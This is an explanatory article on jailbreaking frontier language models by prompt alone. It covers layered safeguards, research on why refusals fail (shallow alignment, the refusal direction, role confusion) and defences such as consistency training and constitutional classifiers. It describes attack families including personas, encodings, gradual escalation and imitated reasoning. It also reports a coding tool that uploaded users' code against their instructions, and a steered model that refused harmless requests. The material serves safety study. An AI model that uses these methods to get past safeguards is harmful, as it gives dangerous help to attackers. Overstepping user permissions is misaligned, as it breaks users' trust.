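# Jailbreaking frontier AI models with prompts alone

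## What is a jailbreak by prompt alone?

A large language model is a program that answers text with text, and the text a person sends it is a prompt. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers sell access to such models. The most capable, called frontier models, can write large programs, explain laboratory procedures and find security holes in software. Some of that help would be dangerous if given to someone who meant harm, so developers put safeguards in and around their models to try to prevent it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

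In a jailbreak "by prompt alone", the attacker reaches the model through either the text box in an app or the public programming interface, which other companies pay to use so that their software can send text to the model and get text back. The programming interface gives an attacker somewhat more freedom, since they can write their own standing instructions and send thousands of attempts from a script. Either way, the attacker can change only the wording of what they send, and cannot see inside the model or switch off any of the systems around it.

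Published definitions differ on which safeguards a prompt must get past to count as a jailbreak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI counts any technique that gets past the safeguards, including trained refusals, input and output filters, and monitors that read the model's reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of that model at release, uses the word for prompts that get around the model's own refusal training. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in that part of the card on the model without the product's filters. A prompt can therefore count as a jailbreak in a developer's test and still fail against the product. The wider definition matters more for misuse, because an ordinary user has to get past all the safeguards at once.

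### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a frontier model to find a flaw in a payment company's software and write code that exploits it. The user could be a criminal or a security tester the company hired. Anthropic classes such work as "high-risk dual use" in a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, where "dual use" means useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. The two requests differ in who is asking and with whose permission, and a typed message can't prove either.

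Developers decide some of what a model will do for a user before the user types anything. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 has heavy safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos 5 has fewer and is available only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI likewise reserves Astra's most advanced security abilities for vetted users. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts the company assesses as higher risk get a version of the model that refuses more.

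The developer, or the business whose app the person is using, places standing instructions before the user's request, usually where the user can't see them. These instructions, called the system prompt, describe the product and set rules for the model's behaviour. But the model receives them as text, just as it receives the user's message, so the system prompt is a weak barrier by itself.

The request then goes to a safety classifier, a separate AI system, smaller than the main model, that blocks requests it classifies as harmful. Anthropic trains the classifiers around Fable 5 to distinguish four kinds of request: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual use, such as building exploits; low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find; and benign use, such as debugging. The classifiers should block everything in the first two groups. They also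 deliberately block a large part of the third, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of probably harmless requests the safety margin. Because of the margin, legitimate users get some refusals, but a harmful request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The classifier should block the payment-software request. The user would then see a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead.

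If the classifier misses a harmful request, the main model may still refuse it because of refusal training, in which the developer gives the model many harmful requests and reinforces answers that decline them. The refusal then comes from the model itself rather than from a separate program.

If the model answers anyway, classifiers check the answer too, because a request that looks harmless can still produce a harmful answer. The security company NeuralTrust describes a two-stage check in its summary of OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier, which needs little enough compute to run on every conversation, flags those that touch on cyberattacks or biology. A slower model, trained to reason about safety policy, then decides whether the response violates that policy. For some models, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer partway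 through.

The last layer acts after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days and reviews them for patterns of misuse, a policy that Anthropic says has lost it goodwill with customers. OpenAI bans accounts. These measures can cut a person off before the next answer, and they let the developer see which prompts got through, but they can't recall an answer already sent.

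Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. Its value depends on whether the layers fail separately. If three layers each miss one harmful request in ten, and they miss independently, one request in a thousand gets past all three. If the same odd phrasing fools every layer, one in ten gets through. The figure for any real system probably lies between those two. OpenAI says it trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Jailbreakers spend much of their effort looking for wording that fools several layers at once.

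### What a jailbreak is not

On 8 July 2026 SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5. Within hours a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator had typed prompts into the model and posted screenshots of some of the replies, which appeared to show it giving prohibited answers on drugs, explosives and malicious software. The new frontier model was soon described as "hacked" on its first day. The security vendor Penligent reviewed the public record in *Grok 4.5 Jailbreak Exposes the Limits of AI Safety Guardrails* and found no evidence that anyone had entered SpaceXAI's servers, copied the model, or reached customer accounts or other users' data.

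Penligent also noted that the screenshots show only that certain answers appeared. They don't include the number of failed attempts, the full conversations or any check that the answers were correct. Better evidence came three weeks later, when FAR.AI, which was not involved in the dispute, reported on its leaderboard that prompts could reliably break Grok 4.5's safeguards. The model was therefore vulnerable to prompts, although no break-in had come to light.

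A jailbreaker uses the service as any customer does and gets only what the model writes back, whereas a break-in works through a software bug or a stolen password and can expose other customers' data. The coverage of Grok obscured this difference by combining two stories. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, in *Grok 4.5发布后遭安全质疑* (2026), reported the jailbreak alongside a separate finding that Grok's command-line coding tool was uploading users' entire code folders to the company without permission, even when users told it not to read local files. The uploading is a serious privacy complaint, but it concerns what the company's own tool did to its users, and nobody had to trick a model for it to happen.

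Changing a model's weights is a different kind of attack from prompting. The weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that are set in training and determine what the model writes. Anyone with a copy can train the model further until it stops refusing, and can run it on their own machines without classifiers. Layered safeguards therefore protect a model only while its developer controls where it runs. Some developers publish their weights, so attackers don't always need to steal them. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said in a talk that safeguards had made "much, much less progress" against attackers who have the weights. Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks* that such attackers can remove any guardrails.

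Prompt injection is the hardest related attack to distinguish from a jailbreak, because it also works through text. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection someone else puts hostile text in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes a case from August. A researcher at the security firm Adversa showed that a prepared web page could make Grok send a user's chats and personal information to an outsider when the user had only wanted a summary of the page.

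Sources use these terms differently. OpenAI calls prompt injection through web pages "indirect" and reserves "direct" for a user's attempts to override the developer's instructions. Penligent notes that OWASP, which publishes widely used security guidance, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. A single trick can also serve both purposes. SC Media reports that the method behind the Grok leak had also been used to get around safety rules in Google's Gemini. Readers can usually tell which kind of attack a report describes by asking who typed the text and whom it harms.

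People often post a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it is given, as proof that they have jailbroken the model. Extracting the prompt may embarrass a company or reveal how a business designed its product, but it doesn't make the model give dangerous help. Anthropic excludes system prompt extraction from its jailbreak work and publishes Claude's system prompts itself.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

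Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. In Anthropic's scheme, the mildest are minor jailbreaks, in which a request gets past the classifier but falls within the safety margin, so the answer is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. It is harmful if the developer really meant to stop that behaviour, though it still confines the attacker to a small area. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that works across a category of harmful requests.

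Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ on how broadly it must work. FAR.AI requires the technique to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Davies gives a more practical test, which is whether the technique works as a recipe that gets someone through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. A technique that works on 60 percent of requests fails FAR.AI's threshold but might still pass Davies's test for an attacker whose project needs only those requests.

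Testers care so much about this kind of jailbreak because a real attack requires help with many different tasks. Someone attacking a company's network has to get in, gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine, avoid detection and carry the data out. Each stage calls for different help, and Anthropic's lists of blocked uses include all of them. A narrow jailbreak that helps only with getting in leaves the attacker without help for the later stages. The need for continued help is even greater with biological weapons, because laboratory work goes wrong and a novice has to keep asking questions. OpenAI reasons that such a person would probably need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps", so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer of safeguards.

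A long project is hard to complete with a jailbreak because every necessary request has to succeed. If a project needs answers to ten different requests, and a technique works on each with a probability of 75 percent, right at FAR.AI's threshold, the chance of getting all ten with one try each is 0.75 to the tenth power, or about 6 percent, assuming the outcomes are independent. Three independent tries per request would raise it to about 85 percent. Real tries are less independent than that, since a request that fails once may well fail again for the same reason. Persistence still helps the attacker a great deal, but it also leaves more suspicious messages for the developer's reviewers to find.

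Anthropic's strategy follows this thinking. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said it aimed to keep jailbreaks narrow, or to make universal ones very difficult to produce, and to rely on monitoring to shut down the attacks that succeed. It suspected that no developer could yet achieve perfect resistance, and thought someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

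A jailbreak's breadth usually matters most, but a single answer can be bad enough by itself, for example if it reveals an unknown critical flaw in software that millions of people run. Anthropic's draft scheme for rating jailbreaks lets assessors raise the score of a narrow technique in such a case. OpenAI points out that a patient user can also put together a harmful project from individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions and accounts, and may not need a jailbreak for any of them.

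### From role-play to layered safeguards

Jailbreaking is about as old as the public chatbot. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, users began trading prompts that asked the model to play a character with no rules. These prompts often worked through much of 2023, because the model's own training was the main safeguard. Developers trained against the patterns that circulated, and users wrote new ones. By 2025 the leading developers had begun to add more safeguards around the model. Davies describes his team's work with Anthropic on "constitutional classifiers", filters trained from written rules about what to allow, and with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. He compares two models released six months apart, one that his team broke in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public and a later one that took them more than seven hours. The team had also broken every other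 model they tried. Davies credits the gain mainly to deliberate spending on safeguards, and only a small part of it to models becoming more capable. In April 2026 the cyber safeguards section alone of OpenAI's document on GPT-5.5 had separate headings for safety training, a conversation monitor, action against individual accounts and trust-based access. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5 that June. With Astra, in September, OpenAI returned to the oldest safeguard and put much of its new effort into the model's own refusals.

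## Why can wording alone defeat a model's trained refusals?

Refusal training makes a model less likely to write harmful answers but leaves its ability to write them largely intact. In pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing, which gives it nearly all its knowledge, including chemistry and programming. Shorter rounds of training then teach it to follow instructions and to decline harmful ones. The knowledge needed for a harmful answer is still in the weights afterwards, so a jailbreaker looks for wording that makes the model likely to give that answer again.

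### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why wording alone can defeat a model's refusals. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can bring these aims into conflict. For example, a harmful request might come with harmless-looking rules about the form of the answer that an ordinary refusal would break. Training has penalised the model both for ignoring harmless instructions and for answering harmful requests, so either response conflicts with its training, and sometimes the model complies.

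The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may therefore follow a request it would otherwise refuse if the request is written in a form that the model can read but that its safety training never included, such as a computer encoding.

The team tested 30 ways of prompting on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would), and labelled the answers by hand. When they sent the requests plainly, GPT-4 answered 3 percent of them and Claude none. Most simple tricks worked on fewer than half of them. The best combination of tricks got on-topic answers to 94 percent of the requests with GPT-4 and 81 percent with Claude, and at least one method worked for every request. On another 317 requests, which the team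 had not looked at while designing the attacks, at least one of the top three methods worked for 96 percent with GPT-4 and 99 percent with Claude.

The best evidence for competing objectives comes from small changes to the prompts. Instructions that steered GPT-4 away from its usual refusal phrases worked on 25 percent of the requests, and reversing them lowered that to zero. Asking for an agreeable opening worked on 22 percent, compared with 6 percent for a neutral greeting. The prompts were otherwise much the same, so the conflict with refusal seems to explain the differences in success.

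Mismatched generalisation can get worse as models become more capable. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand requests written in a standard computer encoding, and it gave harmful answers to 3 percent of them. GPT-4, which could read the encoding, gave harmful answers to 34 percent. Wei and colleagues concluded that greater capability does not by itself make a model harder to jailbreak, since safety training has to cover each new kind of text the model can read. More scale wouldn't resolve competing objectives either, because that conflict lies in what developers train the model to do.

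Training against particular tricks also had limits. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt in the study, probably because Anthropic had trained it to. It refused even a harmless request in the same role-play, but other methods still jailbroke it.

The study used closed models, so the team could only infer what was happening inside them. The team also counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking whether it was correct. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two-part account a "prominent hypothesis". More direct evidence has come from open models, whose weights researchers can inspect.

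### Refusal in the first few words

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on all the text before it, including the answer so far, so the opening of the answer strongly influences the rest.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how strongly the first words of a response influence the rest. They gave 330 harmful instructions to a version of Llama-2-7B that had no safety training, and it answered 68.6 percent of them harmfully. When they started the same model's responses with the first words of a standard apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1 percent. For Gemma-7B, the same change lowered the rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. The models had learned from pretraining that text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. A developer could therefore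 make a model look safe by training it only to begin its responses to harmful requests with a refusal.

Developers' actual training seems to have done something close to that. Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared, token by token, the predictions of the safety-trained models with those of their untrained counterparts. The predictions differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. Simple probability explains why such training can still look successful:

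P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

Safety training can bring the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor. If a prompt's wording gets the model past its opening, the second factor is still nearly as large as it was before training.

To test this, the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer to the safety-trained Llama model. It continued harmfully in 42.1 percent of cases when given five tokens and in 57.0 percent when given forty. Someone typing into a chat app can't write the start of the model's reply, although some programming interfaces have allowed it. A prompt can get a similar result indirectly by making an agreeable opening more likely. This is where competing objectives come in, because once an instruction has led the model to open agreeably, its tendency to continue text plausibly also works against a refusal.

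Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training data. People who write example answers don't start helping with a bomb and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers. If it always opens with a refusal, it never writes the harmful middle of an answer, so it is never penalised for it.

Further training that added the missing examples, 256 harmful answers that break off into a refusal, cut the success rate with forty supplied tokens from 57.0 to 4.5 percent. The training helped less against prompts with machine-optimised text added at the end, where attack success fell from 36.5 to 18.4 percent of requests on one set and from 65.6 to 19.0 percent on another. The model's general usefulness hardly changed.

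These were small models from 2023 and 2024. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, citing Qi and colleagues, but other recent work suggests that particular training methods cause the problem. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared staged safety training with a standard method on three models. The staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total, and the difference held between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of standard training has usually faded.

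A model may also have more information about harm than its answers show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harmfulness grew clearer as a harmful answer got longer, yet the model kept writing. This suggests that detecting harm and refusing are partly separate processes.

### The refusal direction

Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which successive layers update. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a concept often corresponds to a direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the lists for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at each layer and at several positions in the prompt,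 then kept the difference that best controlled refusal.

They tested the result by removing it and adding it. If x is the model's activity at some point and r is the refusal direction scaled to length one, the removal is

x′ = x − (r · x) r

The dot product r · x measures how far the activity points along the refusal direction, and the formula subtracts that much. Applying this change at every layer made 13 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, give unsafe answers to requests they normally refused. Adding the direction instead made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on most tests of knowledge and mathematics, so whatever produces refusals is fairly separate from the model's abilities.

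Removing a direction requires access to the model's weights, which a person with only a text box doesn't have. But a prompt can also suppress activity along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues added a machine-generated string to 128 harmful requests to a small model, Qwen 1.8B. Activity along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length had no such effect. The model components that contribute most to that direction shifted their attention from the request to the added string. This result comes from one string on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues caution that it doesn't fully explain how even such strings work.

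*HARC* (2026) covers a wider range of jailbreaks and tracks separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. A well-known persona prompt weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. An automated method that rewrites requests suppressed the harmfulness signal, even though some refusal signal was present. A method that disguises requests as computer code suppressed both, so the model's activity looked much like its activity on a harmless prompt. With the persona and the automated rewriting, a strong refusal signal appeared once the model was answering, but too late to stop the answer. This fits well with what Qi and colleagues found about openings.

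*Minionese* (2026) describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that also separated the two signals, showing that models can still register a request as harmful when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. A refusal therefore seems to require at least two steps, and wording can interfere with either. The model has to register the harm, and that signal has to produce a refusal before the answer gets going.

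The original claim of a single direction now looks too simple. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds and those made because a task is beyond the model. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related ones lay closer together. Pushing the model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core, with additions that shape the style of the refusal. But the basic effect has survived. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the direction again in two newer open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked that adding and removing it had the expected effects. Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not carry over to the largest proprietary models,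 and these replications on small models don't settle that.

### Role confusion

The system prompt, the user's message, web pages and the model's own earlier words all reach the model as text, so developers tag each part with its source and train the model to give some sources more authority than others. For example, a user's message should not override the system prompt, and the model should treat a web page as information, not as instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these tags determine how a model represents the source of a piece of text.

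The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to estimate from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to each token. The training text was ordinary web writing, with each passage repeated inside every kind of tag. Only the tag varied, so the probes could learn only how tags affect the model's activity. The researchers then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening in which the model had reasoned before answering. The reasoning scored 85 percent as the model's own reasoning with correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's words. The style of the text almost entirely outweighed the tags. Tests on real conversations with four open models gave a similar result for text written in the style of a user.

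This matters for jailbreaks because a model tends to act on its own reasoning without questioning it again. The researchers sent six OpenAI models 313 harmful requests along with text that imitated this reasoning. Plain requests and standard jailbreaks succeeded at most 4 percent of the time. With the imitated reasoning, the success rate was more than 80 percent for three of the models and 17 to 52 percent for the three in the GPT-5 family.

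The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications worked on 60 percent of requests and plausible ones on 63 percent. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the characteristic style, average success fell from 61 to 10 percent. The probes could also predict the outcome before the model began writing. Success was 9 percent among the attempts with the least role confusion and 90 percent among those with the most. These results suggest that this kind of jailbreak works because of the style of the text, not because the argument persuades the model.

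Ye and colleagues could probe only open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the explanation for GPT-5 is an inference from its behaviour. They also note that many jailbreaks don't impersonate a more trusted source, so role confusion explains one family of attacks well but doesn't replace the other causes.

It is also awkward to fix. A developer can train a model to distrust known imitations of its reasoning, but if the model can't tell the imitations from the real thing, it will also distrust its own reasoning, which will then be less useful.

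### What the common kinds of jailbreak exploit

Many jailbreaks disguise a request as education, research or safety work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy* treats this as a case of competing objectives, because the disguise strengthens the model's pull towards being helpful. The disguise also exploits real uncertainty about the user's purpose, since many teachers and researchers do ask such questions.

Personas and fiction also exploit competing objectives. The prompt includes a harmless-looking instruction to stay in character, which the model would violate by refusing. The *HARC* measurements suggest that the model may still detect the harm but not refuse.

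In gradual escalation, each message asks for only slightly more than the last, so no single step looks like the requests that safety training taught the model to refuse. The earlier answers probably help the attacker too, because a refusal is a less natural continuation after the model has complied many times.

An attacker who splits a task into harmless-looking parts may not need a jailbreak, because refusal training that judges one request at a time gives the model little reason to refuse any of them. Unusual languages and encodings are the simplest way to exploit mismatched generalisation, where the model can read the text but its refusal training may not extend to it.

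Attackers can combine these approaches. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) reports that a combination succeeded in five of seven harm categories on a small open OpenAI model, while a single technique succeeded in one. Developers can train against each familiar technique, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques.

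Newer models hold their refusals better. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) tested models that use software tools over long tasks. After an initial refusal, GPT-3.5 Turbo went on to an unsafe outcome in 52 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 27 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 percent. Repetition still helped the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3 percent of tests in a single run, but 11 percent at least once over ten runs. If every test had carried an independent 3 percent risk on each run, about 26 percent would have failed at least once, so the failures seem to cluster in certain tests. If so, an attacker gains more from finding a weak spot than from repeating the same attempt.

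Even heavily trained models have such weak spots. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attacker got 620 answers from Fable 5 that at least four of five AI judges confirmed as harmful.

### Training a model to ignore the wording

If a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request inside a story, it already has the right behaviour but fails to apply it consistently. Consistency training starts from this observation. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) paired plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions and kept the pairs where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model. They then trained the model to respond to each jailbreak with its own refusal of the plain request. Nobody had to write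 new refusals, so the examples stayed in line with the developer's current policy.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks fell from 67.8 to 2.9 percent. But the trained model also refused substantially more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, answering about 75 percent of them on average across two test sets. The researchers think that adding examples of these harmless requests would reduce the problem, but they did not test this.

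They also tried training the model so that its internal activity just before answering a jailbreak prompt matched its activity for the plain request. The model then answered about 88 percent of harmless requests, more than with training on written replies, but jailbreaks still succeeded in 38 percent of attempts on average, against 6 percent with written replies. The team had thought the internal version might work better, and earlier findings about the refusal direction also pointed that way.

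Irpan and colleagues tested static attacks, which reuse fixed prompt patterns without change. Some of these jailbreaks were of kinds the model had seen in training. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises based on the model's responses, is a harder test. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) used one in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* to compare the older method with their new version of it.

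The new version trains on answers that the model writes as training goes along. The model reads the jailbreak prompt and writes a reply. A frozen copy of the original model reads only the plain request and scores each token of that reply by how likely it would have been to write it. For each token, the training signal is

log P(token, given the jailbreak) − log P(token, given the plain request)

where the first probability comes from the model in training and the second from the frozen copy. Lowering the average of this difference pushes the model to reply to the jailbreak as it would have replied to the plain request. Because the replies are the model's own, training keeps correcting what it currently does, whereas the older method uses a set of replies fixed in advance.

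The team trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. The attacker succeeded on an average of 97 percent of the held-out harmful behaviours against three undefended open models, about 5 percent after the older training, and close to none after the new training. These figures come from the paper's detailed results, because its abstract and introduction contradict each other on the older method. The older training also seriously damaged one model, gpt-oss-20b, whose accuracy fell below 10 percent on all three tests of general ability. The new training preserved much more of that ability.

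The results are promising, but they cover only three fairly small models and 100 held-out behaviours, and the attacker was a small model trained for a limited number of rounds. A persistent human might find attacks it missed. Consistency training also assumes that the model handles the plain request correctly. If it doesn't, training can make the model consistently unsafe. The method also needs a plain version of the request for comparison, which may not exist when a user has split a harmful task into parts that are each acceptable.

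### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI took another approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training puts too much weight on what the user seems to intend. In their example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details on igniting a firework material from a distance when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when the same request was reworded to make its purpose sound more suspicious.

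Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

r = h × s

A seriously unsafe answer gets a safety score of s = 0 and earns no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low helpfulness score, h. For a dual-use request, the model usually does best by explaining the subject in general terms and leaving out the details that would help someone do harm. If the whole request is off limits, the model can still earn some reward by explaining why and suggesting a safe alternative. Disguising the purpose of a request should therefore help an attacker less, because the details are just as dangerous however the request is worded.

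The researchers compared the two kinds of training on models that otherwise had the same design and data, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. Safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts, kept it about the same on openly malicious ones, and made safe answers more helpful. Safety fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity, but the remaining unsafe answers were generally less severe.

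GPT-5 also did better than o3, with safety gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differed in many other ways. On 620 prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. Because these percentages cover only unsafe answers, they show that GPT-5's failures were milder but don't measure how often it failed.

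OpenAI ran these tests on its own models and mostly used AI graders. It also had outside reviewers compare the models' answers to 2,000 prompts. The reviewers didn't know which model had produced each answer and didn't see OpenAI's policy. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87 percent for the refusal-trained model. They also more often found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful.

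The prompts came from everyday use, so the study shows more about ambiguous requests than about determined attacks. In the role-confusion experiments, the GPT-5 models had this training and still complied with 17 to 52 percent of harmful requests. Rewarding safe answers during training can't guarantee a safe answer to a prompt unlike any the model saw in that training.

Models may also use the middle ground less often than the method's name suggests. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test with images as well as text, the GPT-5 family gave more safe completions than any other group of models, but its average was only 7.9 percent. Larger models in the test still mostly either refused or complied. Later work such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to keep the refusal and add an explanation and safer alternatives. Neither approach does much to stop a user who splits a harmful task into parts, because the model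 can give a safe and helpful answer to each one.

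## Why do filters around the model also miss things?

A safety classifier is separate from the main model, so wording that pushes the model towards helping doesn't necessarily affect the classifier. Classifiers have made jailbreaking much harder, but they still miss some harmful requests. Attackers can disguise their requests, and even when a request is undisguised, it is often unclear what the person will do with the answer.

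### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's classifiers are the most fully documented. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how the company built the first of them to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry, and the blocked list includes purifying restricted chemicals.

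A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The developers translate and reword these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. They add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors so that the classifier also learns what not to block. When a new threat appears, they can edit the rules and use them to generate new training data.

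The first system had two classifiers, both language models that Anthropic trained further for this task. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after each token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If p₁ is the estimate after the first token and pₜ the estimate after token t, the system stops the answer once

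max(p₁, …, pₜ) > threshold

Taking the maximum means harmless text later in the answer can't cancel an earlier alarm. The developer chooses the threshold, and a lower one stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from human attackers to see how much each part contributed. Attacks succeeded about 14 percent of the time against a model with refusal training alone, 2 percent with an input classifier added, and 0.5 percent with both classifiers. Even a model without safety training gave a successful answer only 16 percent of the time, probably because the attackers had reworded many questions so heavily that the meaning had changed.

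### Private and public attacks on the first system

Those prompts came from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) trying to get answers to ten questions about weapons, for up to $15,000 per jailbreak. None of their 113 reports contained all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, though nine contained more than six. No report contained more than five answers with about as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

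This prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which Sharma and colleagues call impractically high. They then built a version that used less compute and had fuller rules about harmless chemistry. Its classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The new version raised refusals of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. But the bounty hunters had attacked only the prototype, so the paper's two best-known results, thousands of hours of human attack and a very low rate of false refusals, come from different systems.

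The bounty also uncovered a simple engineering error. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic found that its software was releasing up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. The user therefore received harmful text even though the classifier had worked correctly.

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part and spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

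Anthropic points out two ways the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer had enough detail, whereas a novice trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and trained the classifiers against the jailbreaks those people found. But a determined attacker could spend much longer than a week.

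The software developer Simon Willison criticised the earlier bounty for counting only a single jailbreak that answered every question, because one that answered some of them would also expose a concerning gap. The bounty's results give this objection some support, since the hardest question was answered in only four reports and the easiest in more than thirty. Someone who needed only the easier information would have found the system much weaker than the headline result suggests.

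### Reading both halves of a conversation

Further testing exposed a weakness in the design. The input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier checked only the answer, so an attacker could make each look harmless on its own. Some jailbreaks scattered pieces of a request through a longer, innocent-looking text. Others got the model to answer in substitute words that only someone who had read the prompt would understand.

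The disguises also made the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of them correctly, but only 32.3 percent under one jailbreak and 49 percent under another. This difference between the jailbreaks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy even less.

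Their first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request that produced it. This worked better but took 50% more compute to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front, which checks every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because an alarm only sends the exchange to the larger classifier for another check.

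The last version replaces the small classifier with a probe on the main model's internal activity:

p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b)

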